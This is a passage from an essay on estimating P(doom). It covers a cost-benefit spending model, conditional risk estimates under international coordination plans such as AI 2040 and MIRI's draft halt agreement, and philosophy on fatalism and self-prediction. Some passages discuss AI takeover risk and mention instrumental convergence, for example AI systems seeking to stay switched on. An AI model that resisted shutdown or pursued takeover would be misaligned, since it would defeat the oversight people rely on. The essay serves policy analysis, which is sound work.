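Because these numbers are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Giving weight to a future population as large as today's raises the average to 18.4%.

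The formula uses an inaction estimate, δ₀, rather than an overall estimate, to calculate the risk under each level of spending. Using an overall estimate in place of δ₀ would lead to too little spending. Suppose a government plans to spend 15.8% of GDP, so its advisers correctly put the overall risk at 0.67%. If another department uses 0.67% as δ₀, it will calculate that the best level of spending is between 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP and recommend a cut, even though the risk is that low only because of the planned spending.

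The main weakness of the model is that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of spending removes. A fivefold change in this assumption is enough to cut the best level of spending in the main example from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Jones also assumes that extra effort never increases the risk, and that one decision-maker spends on behalf of everyone. A country that spent 15.8% of its GDP on safety might gain little if its rivals spent nothing. The 8.1% is an average of the best spending levels for decision-makers who each know the values that apply to them, so it may not be the best level for a government that has to choose without knowing those values.

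These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but the case for substantial spending does not depend on exact percentages or unusual moral views. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the longtermist argument about future generations.

### What people use a single figure for

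Most people who state or ask for a P(doom) are not choosing between policies. Some want to raise the alarm, and giving a number can be very effective. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Researchers had given similar figures for years, but many people were hearing them for the first time.

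Vaguer language might not have had the same effect. A participant in the 2026 LessWrong discussion observed that AI researchers will call the risk "high", but climate scientists say that about climate change too. Many of the AI researchers are cheerful and don't mention that they expect to die, so asking for a number is often the only way to find out.

Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to the head of safety at Boeing announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. For an aircraft, that number is enough to act on, because everybody knows they can refuse to board. People have no equally obvious response to an overall estimate of the risk from AI, and some took Hubinger's statement for marketing. In the same week, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he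 expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. He gave no number, but his warning depends on a condition that people can influence.

#### Setting priorities

Someone deciding which danger to work on may need only a rough figure. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, argues that if the existential risk from AI is above 1%, it is larger than the risk from nuclear war, pandemics or anything else. On this view, the same projects would be worth funding whether the true figure is 2% or 90%.

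One commenter, who works on setting priorities, disagreed so strongly that they would prefer widely trusted estimates to billions of dollars for reducing the risk. They pointed out that a government deciding whether to race for AGI has to weigh the danger of an accident against the danger of someone else building it first. If the accident is the greater danger, racing is a mistake, and if not, it may be justified. This is a good argument for more precision, but the government would need an estimate of the risk under each choice, because even a very precise overall estimate would not help it decide.

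Another commenter noted that the value of working on a danger depends on how much one can change it. The post's author agreed, and argued that cutting the risk either from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would make the expected value of the future ten times as large. That is true only of the second cut, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth. But both cuts add nine percentage points, so by the expected utility formula they are worth the same. The author was therefore right that the starting point doesn't matter, at least when the reduction is the same size.

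An order of magnitude is often enough in Jones's model too. Halving the starting risk from 1% to 0.5% roughly halves the best level of spending, but a tenfold cut to 0.1% reduces it to zero. The estimate also has to be of the right probability, because a person's estimate given inaction can be a hundred times their overall estimate. Confusing the two could be a bigger mistake than getting the order of magnitude wrong.

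#### Finding out where people disagree

Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, asks every guest for their P(doom). He conceded in the 2026 discussion that if everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. He thought, for example, that a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark said above 90% and Ball said below 0.1%. Shapira believes this difference explains most of their disagreement about policy.

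A gap that wide doesn't show what the two people disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to identify the source of disagreement in a similar case. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

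The worried group and the sceptics both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about when AI would become far more capable than people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, so much of the original gap came from the period and the outcome in the question.

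The study also counts against the suggestion in *In partial defence of p(doom)* that a low number can be used as a sign that someone hasn't met the arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and both groups could summarise the other side's case well. Evidence from AI experts more generally gives the suggestion some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least worried were the least familiar with ideas like this. But people who are already worried probably read more about the subject, so the survey can't show that learning the arguments would have changed anyone's mind.

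*In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a figure of about 80% and attributes most of the other 20% to the chance that the US government stops anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. This explanation is far more useful than the number because it implies that the estimate without such a ban is close to 100%, and it identifies the action that would make the difference.

Follow-up questions can reveal this. In the comments on *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, its author suggested asking, instead of P(doom), how likely we are to survive if we do nothing or carry on at the current pace, and how much sustained effort could reduce the risk. Ball might answer that the risk is below 0.1% with or without any effort, in which case he and Tegmark disagree about the technology. Or he might say that the risk would be 5% if nobody acted, but that he is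 at least 98% sure people will act and succeed. That answer would give him and Tegmark much more to discuss about governments.

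## How international coordination changes the figure

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the chance of an AI takeover separately for different levels of political effort. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He described five plans, from the most political will to the least:

- Plan A: countries cooperate closely, which gives researchers about ten years to work on safety while AI advances slowly and under control.
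- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work.
- Plan C: the leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Plan D: a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support.
- Plan E: hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The Plan E figure is close to an inaction estimate, since developers keep building AI and almost nobody works on preventing a takeover. An overall estimate based on these plans falls between the two figures.

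If the chance of Plan A rose from 5% to 10%, and the extra 5 percentage points came entirely from Plan E, the overall estimate would fall by 5% of the 68-point difference between the two plans, or 3.4 percentage points. It would fall by less if the world would otherwise have followed one of the plans in between.

Although Plan A is the safest, Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on advancing Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. A plan's low risk is a reason to want it, but whether to work on it also depends on how much that work could achieve.

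### Estimates for a deal between the US and China

Greenblatt also co-wrote, with five others, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) also calls this course Plan A, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to slow down, inspect each other's data centres and publish almost all of their AI research.

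Eli Lifland, another of the six, estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover under this plan and its main alternatives, assuming that people attempt each one from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's AI-assisted guide to the scenario, reports his estimates and the range of likelihoods that five of the scenario's authors assigned to each course. The table converts Lifland's figures into risks of takeover and adds a column of invented likelihoods, which fall within those ranges and add up to 100%.

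| Course of action | Risk of takeover | Authors' likelihoods | Likelihood used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% | 10% |
| US sabotages China's AI programme to gain time | 50% | 8–15% | 10% |
| US slows its companies through regulation | 55% | 8–25% | 20% |
| Leading company slows down on its own | 60% | 10–20% | 20% |
| Companies race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% | 40% |

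With these likelihoods, the overall risk of takeover is 61%. This figure is only an illustration, because it leaves out other options such as an indefinite halt. Lifland was also "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, though he was confident that the international slowdown is much safer than the alternatives in the table.

If the chance of the international slowdown doubles to 20% and the other courses become proportionally less likely, the overall estimate falls from 61% to 57%. It falls to 56% if the extra 10 points all come from the race, and only to 59% if they all come from sabotage. Doubling the chance of a deal between the US and China would be a great political achievement but would barely change the overall P(doom), although actually making the deal would cut the risk by more than half.

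This calculation assumes that a deal becomes more likely for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. If governments agree to a deal because of alarming accidents, the risk in every row probably rises too, as in the invented treaty example.

The table's closest estimate to one for inaction is 75%, for a race in which companies still devote at least 1% of their resources to safety. This is only about 1.2 times the illustrative overall estimate, whereas Toby Ord's business-as-usual figure was twice his overall one. Lifland thinks cooperation would help a great deal, but he and the other authors don't expect it, so their overall estimates should stay close to the risk of a race. Someone who agreed with every risk estimate in the table but thought the international slowdown was 60% likely would have an overall estimate of about 43%.

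#### Where the authors disagree

The authors disagree much more about the risk of takeover without international cooperation than with it. Their estimates range from 19% to 30% for the international slowdown, and from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo) for the race. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both recommend a deal, but Kokotajlo must think that replacing the race with one would remove at least 60 percentage points of risk, while for Greenblatt it would remove between 15 and 26.

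These figures help to explain Kokotajlo's 70–80% on the public list of P(doom) estimates. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the world follows Plan A. If he thought the world had an even chance of following Plan A, his overall estimate would be at most about 53%, even if every other course were as dangerous as racing. So his 70–80% depends on his pessimism about governments as well as his view of the technology.

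His 15% is lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover under Plan A, perhaps because he doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe. Greenblatt's 7% from 2025 is lower still. Lifland's estimates are medians over better and worse ways of carrying out each plan, while Greenblatt's first Plan A assumed strong cooperation and a full decade for safety work. Greenblatt may also have become more worried since.

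The chance of an agreement also depends on what counts as one. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, slightly above the 3–15% in Lifland's comparison. A looser definition makes an agreement more likely, but the weaker agreements it includes probably reduce the risk less.

### An 80% estimate with one main way out

The 80% estimate in *In partial defence of p(doom)* depends heavily on one response, because the author's main hope is that the US government prevents superintelligence worldwide. A little of the 20% chance of avoiding doom comes from the possibility that the author is "completely wrong about everything".

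The post doesn't divide the 20% exactly, but suppose the ban accounts for 15 points and the author's possible error for 5. The risk without a ban is then 80 out of 85, or 94%. If the ban became twice as likely, the overall estimate would fall from 80% to 66%. Doubling the chance of the AI 2040 deal lowered the overall estimate by only about 4 points.

Part of the reason is that a ban in this sense is one that has succeeded, so the risk given the ban is close to zero by definition. Lifland's 28% covers attempts at an agreement, including badly executed ones. Comparing the two would require knowing how likely the US government is to attempt a worldwide ban and how often such an attempt would fail.

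The author admits to being badly calibrated on such questions. One reader thought there was at least a 10–20% chance that AI research hits a major obstacle and stalls, which would give people time even without a ban. If that reader is right, the estimate attributes too much of humanity's chance of survival to one government.

### A draft agreement to halt development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's Technical Governance Team draft an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would try to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide until people could build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems, and companies could keep developing specialised ones, such as self-driving cars.

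The agreement limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce a model.

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Developers would need the coalition's approval and supervision to use between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations.

The upper limit is below the amount of computation used to train some models that already existed in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

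The coalition would also ban research into better general-purpose AI methods. Each year, improved algorithms have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as one from today's largest legal run. A single discovery can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brought about two years' worth of progress at once.

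#### How countries would check on one another

The agreement assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other. Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so most of the checks would be on chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

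At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to check that their owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking. Research is harder to monitor because it leaves less physical evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations.

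A country that broke the rules or refused to join would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, members could take stronger measures to disrupt its work.

#### Why they reject weaker measures

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before someone else overtook them.

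Waiting for clearer signs of danger before stopping is also risky, because researchers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as who trains the next one. The number of chips also keeps growing, which makes them harder to find.

Some companies hope to have AI do the alignment research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones are more likely to be dangerous. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but don't think anyone can be confident that five years is enough.

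These arguments show that weaker measures could fail to prevent superintelligence, but such measures could still lower the risk. Lifland's estimates suggest that a slowdown could lower it a great deal. The disagreement is partly about how much risk is tolerable. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so a plan with a 28% chance of takeover would be unacceptable to them even if it were much safer than a race.

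They give no estimate of the risk under their agreement. They believe the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but say it is hard to predict how well its safeguards against violations would work.

#### Halting or slowing down

AI 2040 is sympathetic to an indefinite halt and says it might be better than its own plan. A halt is simpler, so officials with little technical knowledge are less likely to get it wrong. According to Hamamoto, AI 2040 recommends a slowdown because it predicts that a halt would collapse, plausibly within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would also make less progress during a halt because they would have no new models to study, and would be less prepared when the race resumed.

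Nate Soares of MIRI has the opposite worry. In comments collected by the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he doubts that the slowdown would work as written, because people working on alignment with AI systems would probably settle on wrong answers and carry on. He still doesn't think attempting it would be "completely fatal", since it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt. The choice between the two therefore depends mainly on how long someone thinks an agreement would last and how hard they think alignment is.

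### Whether countries would cheat

A country could sign either agreement and still build superintelligence in secret. In AI 2040, companies and governments declare their large purchases and sales of chips, analysts from many countries compare the records, and each side sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, allows for about 1.5% escaping detection. The team calculates that a country would need more than ten years to turn this hidden computing power into a decisive advantage.

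Kokotajlo adds that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the legal ones. This argument works better for a slowdown than for a halt, because during a halt the legal projects stop advancing and even a slow secret project can overtake them. In AI 2040's version of a halt, secret projects appear all over the world, though AI research becomes taboo and progress is at least ten times slower.

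The checks would become less effective as algorithms improved. Alexander thinks that agreements without trust will fail once someone can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers. The MIRI draft's ban on research should delay that, if governments can detect violations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the danger of a secret project and the danger of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

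Cheating makes an agreement less safe, but an agreement with some cheating can still be much safer than a race. Lifland's 28% should already account for cheating, because he estimated what would happen if the plan were attempted, without assuming that everyone complies.

### Whether an agreement only delays the danger

An agreement that holds until 2040 will lower an estimate of the probability of doom by 2035, even if catastrophe follows as soon as the agreement ends. Only an estimate that extends well past the agreement's end can show whether the agreement reduces the risk or just delays it.

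Alexander thinks the greatest danger to Plan A is going too slowly, so that the deal falls apart first. His precedents are mixed. Two treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades before they were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Kokotajlo thinks that if an AI agreement collapsed, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it began, and they would race faster than before.

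AI 2040 tries to prevent this by making new data centres easy to destroy. China builds its new ones in Canada, and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal fails, each country would destroy its own data centres before the other side could seize them. Both would then have roughly as much computing power as before the deal, but the plan requires them to build their most valuable infrastructure where a rival can attack it. One critic could not imagine Canadian voters accepting this.

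An agreement can reduce the risk even if it will probably collapse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 75% without an agreement, 20% if an agreement lasts until researchers solve alignment, and 80% if it collapses. With an even chance of collapse, the risk given an agreement is 50%. The agreement increases the risk only if the chance of collapse is above about 92%. Someone who expects a resumed race to be far more dangerous than the present one should use a lower threshold.

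The extra time helps only if people make progress on safety. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. He thinks a few years might be enough if they worked with a great many AIs that were about as capable as people and honestly trying to help. An optimistic estimate under Plan A therefore assumes that developers can make those AIs trustworthy first.

### Who would hold the power

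Governments could abuse an agreement that gathers chips into monitored facilities and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the current course is much more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. An agreement would give countries time to decide who should control it, and they could limit abuse by sharing authority and defining it narrowly.

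Plan A relies more on openness. Each country would regulate its own companies while others checked the results, so no single global regulator would control AI. Because companies would have to publish their methods, competitors in many countries could catch up, and outsiders could see what values developers were training into their models. Publishing everything would also help anyone planning a secret project, a risk that the MIRI draft avoids by banning the research.

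This objection matters for P(doom) because a permanent dictatorship could also count as an existential catastrophe, and Lifland's risk estimates cover only takeover by misaligned AI. He also estimated the chance of a "great future" at 42% under the international slowdown and 10% under the race. If no future with a takeover is great, then 58% of the futures without a takeover are great under the slowdown, compared with 40% under the race. His estimates therefore imply that cooperation improves the future even when there is no takeover, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the agreement were likely to produce a tyranny.

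Even so, his 42% and 72% leave a 30% chance that Plan A avoids takeover but falls short of a great future. Some of those futures may be permanently bad, so a P(doom) that includes tyranny would be higher than the 28% chance of takeover.

### When there is little risk to remove

Someone who puts the risk under a race at 1% can't expect an agreement to lower it by more than one percentage point. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found AI 2040 very implausible because he doesn't share the assumption that a superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. thezvi agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, though he thinks their forecast is wrong.

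An agreement would have large downsides. Scher and colleagues write that people would go without the benefits of more capable AI, America would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might reveal secrets. They argue that an agreement would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the use of AI to make biological weapons. But they think humanity would probably survive those, and governments might be able to deal with them while giving up less. If takeover is very unlikely, reducing these other dangers is by itself only a weak reason to halt development for decades.

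Supporters of an agreement have to convince people that the risk without one is substantial. A low overall estimate is not an argument against an agreement if the forecaster already assumed that countries would cooperate.

### How likely an agreement is

Many critics of Plan A don't believe it will happen. thezvi's list of common objections begins with the claims that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Greenblatt says it "isn't likely to happen", though he thinks pushing for something like it is worthwhile. These doubts are about the chance of an agreement and don't change the risk if there is one. They raise a person's overall P(doom), and they may be self-fulfilling if each country expects the other to refuse.

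Kokotajlo gives two reasons to think rivals could agree. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together closely during the Second World War even though they distrusted and spied on each other. He also argues that the country in the lead has a selfish reason to sign, because its own superintelligence could turn on it or help its president become a dictator, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do.

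According to Scher and colleagues, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. People in the industry have since begun to ask for coordination. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, whose company would have to obey any such agreement, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

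The letter and the essay should make an agreement somewhat more likely, because politicians can no longer assume that the whole industry would fight it. Neither commits a government to anything. They also provide no evidence of how well an agreement would work, so they are no reason to change Lifland's 28%.

In AI 2040, the AI Futures Project put the international deal before serious domestic regulation. The group has since changed its mind, suggesting in August 2026 that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules to other countries. Hamamoto describes several options, including a temporary pause and a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

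Congress can pass American rules without waiting for other countries, and doing so makes an agreement more likely if those rules show China that the United States is serious. The group also argues that slower American progress would slow China, because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models and benefit from leaked algorithms. If that is right, an American pause could last longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues expect. Otherwise, China might catch up during the pause and have less reason to negotiate.

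Kokotajlo took a similar approach when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He asked for much more transparency from AI companies and for limits on the computing power they use to automate AI research. He cited estimates that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to around 10%. Neither measure needs China's consent, but both could make a later agreement easier to reach. Transparency could show legislators what the companies are doing, and the limits could slow the race while governments negotiate.

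There may not be much time for international coordination. Kokotajlo's personal guess is about a 50% chance that AI can do all of AI research by the end of 2028. In AI 2040, the American president doesn't propose the deal to China until 2029.

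## Estimating an outcome that depends on one's own choices

An American president who is deciding whether to propose an AI deal to China might ask advisers how likely catastrophe is. If the advisers expect no proposal, their overall estimate will be high partly for that reason. The president would be wrong to conclude from it that a deal is hopeless, because the estimate already includes the advisers' guess about what the president will do.

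The author of the 2026 LessWrong post thinks P(doom) leads ordinary people into a similar mistake. The charge is that the term is fatalistic, which means it makes people treat the future as something that happens to them when they could help to decide it. The argument has four premises:

- Probabilities suit spectators. Someone who bets on a match tries to work out who will win and has no effect on the result.
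- People who control an outcome should decide it instead of predicting it. The author asks readers how likely they are to say "Zimbabwe" out loud in the next 60 seconds. An observer might estimate the chance, but the readers themselves should ask what they want to say.
- Stating a prediction can change the outcome. If a man tells his wife there is an 8% chance that they will divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign that he isn't committed and reply with 14%. He then raises his own estimate, and they may talk each other into a divorce.
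- Humanity as a whole controls what happens with AI, because people can agree not to build machines that would make them obsolete.

The author concludes that stating P(doom) without a condition hides people's power to act. Listeners hear that things will go well, will go badly or depend on luck, and none of these gives them a reason to do anything. The author grants that not everyone has much power, and that it can be useful to ask oneself privately how likely humanity is to slow down.

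### The Idle Argument

Greek philosophers knew a similar argument for doing nothing. They called it the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would live a life of complete inaction. Cicero's *De Fato*, translated by H. Rackham in 1942, which he wrote shortly after Julius Caesar's death in 44 BC, applies it to a sick man:

1. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
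2. If he is fated not to recover, he will not recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noted that the argument can be made without the word "fate". It is no stronger or weaker if one says instead that "you will recover" has been either true or false since the beginning of time.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the argument. He accepted that some events, such as Socrates dying on a certain day, will happen whatever anyone does. But other events depend on one another. Milo may be fated to wrestle at Olympia, but he can't wrestle without an opponent. In the same way, a sick man may be fated to recover only because he is also fated to call a doctor. Chrysippus called such linked events "condestinate", in Rackham's translation.

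His reply also applies to probabilities. Suppose a sick man is 80% likely to call a doctor, and his chance of recovery is 90% with a doctor and 40% without. His overall chance of recovery is then 80%. If he hears that number and decides he doesn't need a doctor, his chance falls to 40%. He mistook his overall chance of recovery for his chance under either choice.

Geoffrey Miller complains that people hear P(doom) as a fixed fact of nature. They think of an AI catastrophe as Chrysippus thought of the day of Socrates's death, which was fixed whatever Socrates did. But a catastrophe depends on what people do, so it is much more like the sick man's recovery, which depends on whether he calls a doctor.

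Chrysippus's reply doesn't answer every kind of fatalist. Someone might agree that a treaty would help but think that earlier events have already settled whether governments will sign one. The philosopher Carneades was not satisfied with the reply and attacked the belief in fate itself. He argued that if every event follows from earlier causes, nothing is in our power, but something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the Idle Argument as successful against the Stoics.

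People who estimate P(doom) don't have to take a side in this dispute. A forecaster can be unsure what governments will decide, and so give a treaty a 10% chance, whether or not those decisions are free.

### Whether people can predict their own choices

One participant in the 2026 discussion rejected the Zimbabwe example. He put his chance of saying the word in the next minute at close to zero, since he was typing alone in a room and had no reason to speak. The author replied that people certainly can have probabilities for things they control, but that this participant was also making a choice, and the chance was close to zero because he did not intend to speak.

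Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone who is still deciding what to do can also assign a probability to each option. The dispute is usually known by Isaac Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak version of the claim, that people who are deciding can't be certain which option they will choose, from a strong version, that they can't assign any probabilities to their options at all.

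#### The case against

Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong version, partly with an argument about bets. Bets normally show how likely people think something is. If you would pay at most $90 for a bet that returns $200 when it rains, you think rain is 45% likely.

The bets you would accept don't reveal your probabilities when the bets are about your own actions. Suppose you would feel silly saying "Zimbabwe" aloud and want more than $4 to do it. If a bet costs $10 and pays $15 if you say the word, you should buy it and say the word, for a profit of $5. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, you should refuse it, because $2 isn't worth the embarrassment. The odds are the same in both cases, so your answers show only how much money it takes to make you say "Zimbabwe".

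Levi's own argument goes further. Suppose you would rather stay silent, and someone offers a bet that pays $100 if you do. You should be willing to pay any price up to $100, since you can guarantee a win by keeping quiet. If the highest price you would pay measures your probability, you must be certain that you will stay silent. But Levi also thought that you can't still be choosing whether to do something you are certain you won't do. Saying "Zimbabwe" would then stop being an option before you had decided against it. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, so rules about rational choice would have no options to exclude. Levi avoided this result by denying that people should assign probabilities to options they are still considering.

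Spohn's simpler reason was that such probabilities are useless, because people choose the action they like best, however likely they were to choose it. Levi agreed in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). He accepted that someone could assign probabilities to their own options without contradicting themselves, but called these probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" for making the decision.

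#### The case for

Rabinowicz accepted that bets can't measure these probabilities, because offering a bet changes them. He didn't think this proved that the probabilities don't exist. A cup of water has a temperature even if the thermometer is so hot that it warms the water and can't measure it.

He also thought Levi's argument treated two choices as one. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Likewise, you might be happy to stay silent and buy the bet, but you shouldn't pay $100 for a bet that pays $100 if there is any chance you will blurt the word out. Levi replied that this doubt doesn't arise in his argument, because he was describing someone with full control over both choices. That answers the objection, but it limits the argument to people who are sure they will carry out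 whatever they decide.

As for usefulness, Rabinowicz pointed out that people have limited time to think, so they can save effort by not seriously considering an option that looks unattractive and that they are very unlikely to choose. Saying "Zimbabwe" to an empty room is such an option, and hardly anybody spends a minute weighing the arguments for it.

*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) argues that people who are deciding what to do are uncertain what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. In Hájek's example, you think before dinner that you are 50% likely to order red wine. If Levi is right, this probability must vanish when you start thinking about the wine list and reappear once you have decided, although you have learned nothing that would make you give it up. Even while choosing, you can tell that you are more likely to have red wine than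 to have red wine followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

The decision theorist James Joyce also opposed Levi, but their disagreement may be mostly about words. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't. They imagine someone who carries a digital assistant that keeps predicting her choices while she makes them. She has probabilities for her own actions if its predictions count as part of her beliefs, but she may have none if they don't.

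In another paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price think that people's beliefs about their own actions are suspended while they are deciding. They compare a person who is deciding to an old-fashioned airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. The board showed one time a moment ago and will soon show another, but nobody should rely on it while it changes. They think beliefs are also suspended when anyone needs time to think through new evidence. If Miss Marple was 75% sure at breakfast that the butler did it, and is now considering a clue she found at lunch, it would be misleading to report that she is 75% sure.

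Both sides can therefore accept the participant's answer to the Zimbabwe question. He wasn't deciding whether to say the word, so Levi would let him predict that he wouldn't. If someone had then offered him $100 to say it, he would have had a decision to make. Levi would tell him to stop predicting and choose, while Hájek would let his probability rise as the offer became more tempting. Neither would want him to treat his earlier low probability as a reason to refuse the money.

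Joyce turned this last point into the principle that people who are deciding may ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do. The charge of fatalism is right to the extent that a president shouldn't turn down a treaty because presidents usually do. But that doesn't make the president's probability of signing, or anyone's P(doom), meaningless.

#### How this affects P(doom)

If people can't assign probabilities to their own options, they also can't assign them to anything that depends on those options. Hájek's example is a choice between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. He knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, so he can't say how likely she is to worry without also saying how likely he is to go.

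Rabinowicz gave the general formula. Here, A is the option someone is considering, and D is catastrophe:

P(A) = [P(D) − P(D | not A)] / [P(D | A) − P(D | not A)]

Suppose a president thinks the risk is 20% if they propose a deal and 60% if they don't. A president who also says that P(doom) is 50% has implied a 25% chance that they will make the proposal:

(50% − 60%) / (20% − 60%) = 25%

If Levi is right, a president who is still deciding shouldn't have an overall P(doom). The president can make the decision using only the 20% and the 60%.

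Levi's rule makes almost no practical difference to anyone else, since an ordinary person's choices hardly change the probability of catastrophe. Levi also allowed people to predict what others will do, and even what they themselves will do later. A citizen who says P(doom) is 20% is mostly predicting other people's decisions.

Humanity doesn't have one mind that can weigh the options and choose. Each government, company and voter decides what to do while trying to predict everyone else, and needs probabilities to make those predictions. This weakens a possible defense of the LessWrong post, that humanity is making the decision and its choices change the probability a great deal.

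### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An observer who hides a prediction in a drawer doesn't affect the outcome, but one who announces it might. A contrary person may say "Zimbabwe" if told that she will certainly stay silent, and keep quiet if told that she will say it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the idea that we can't always predict what free agents will choose, however much we know about them and their circumstances, even if they don't choose at random.

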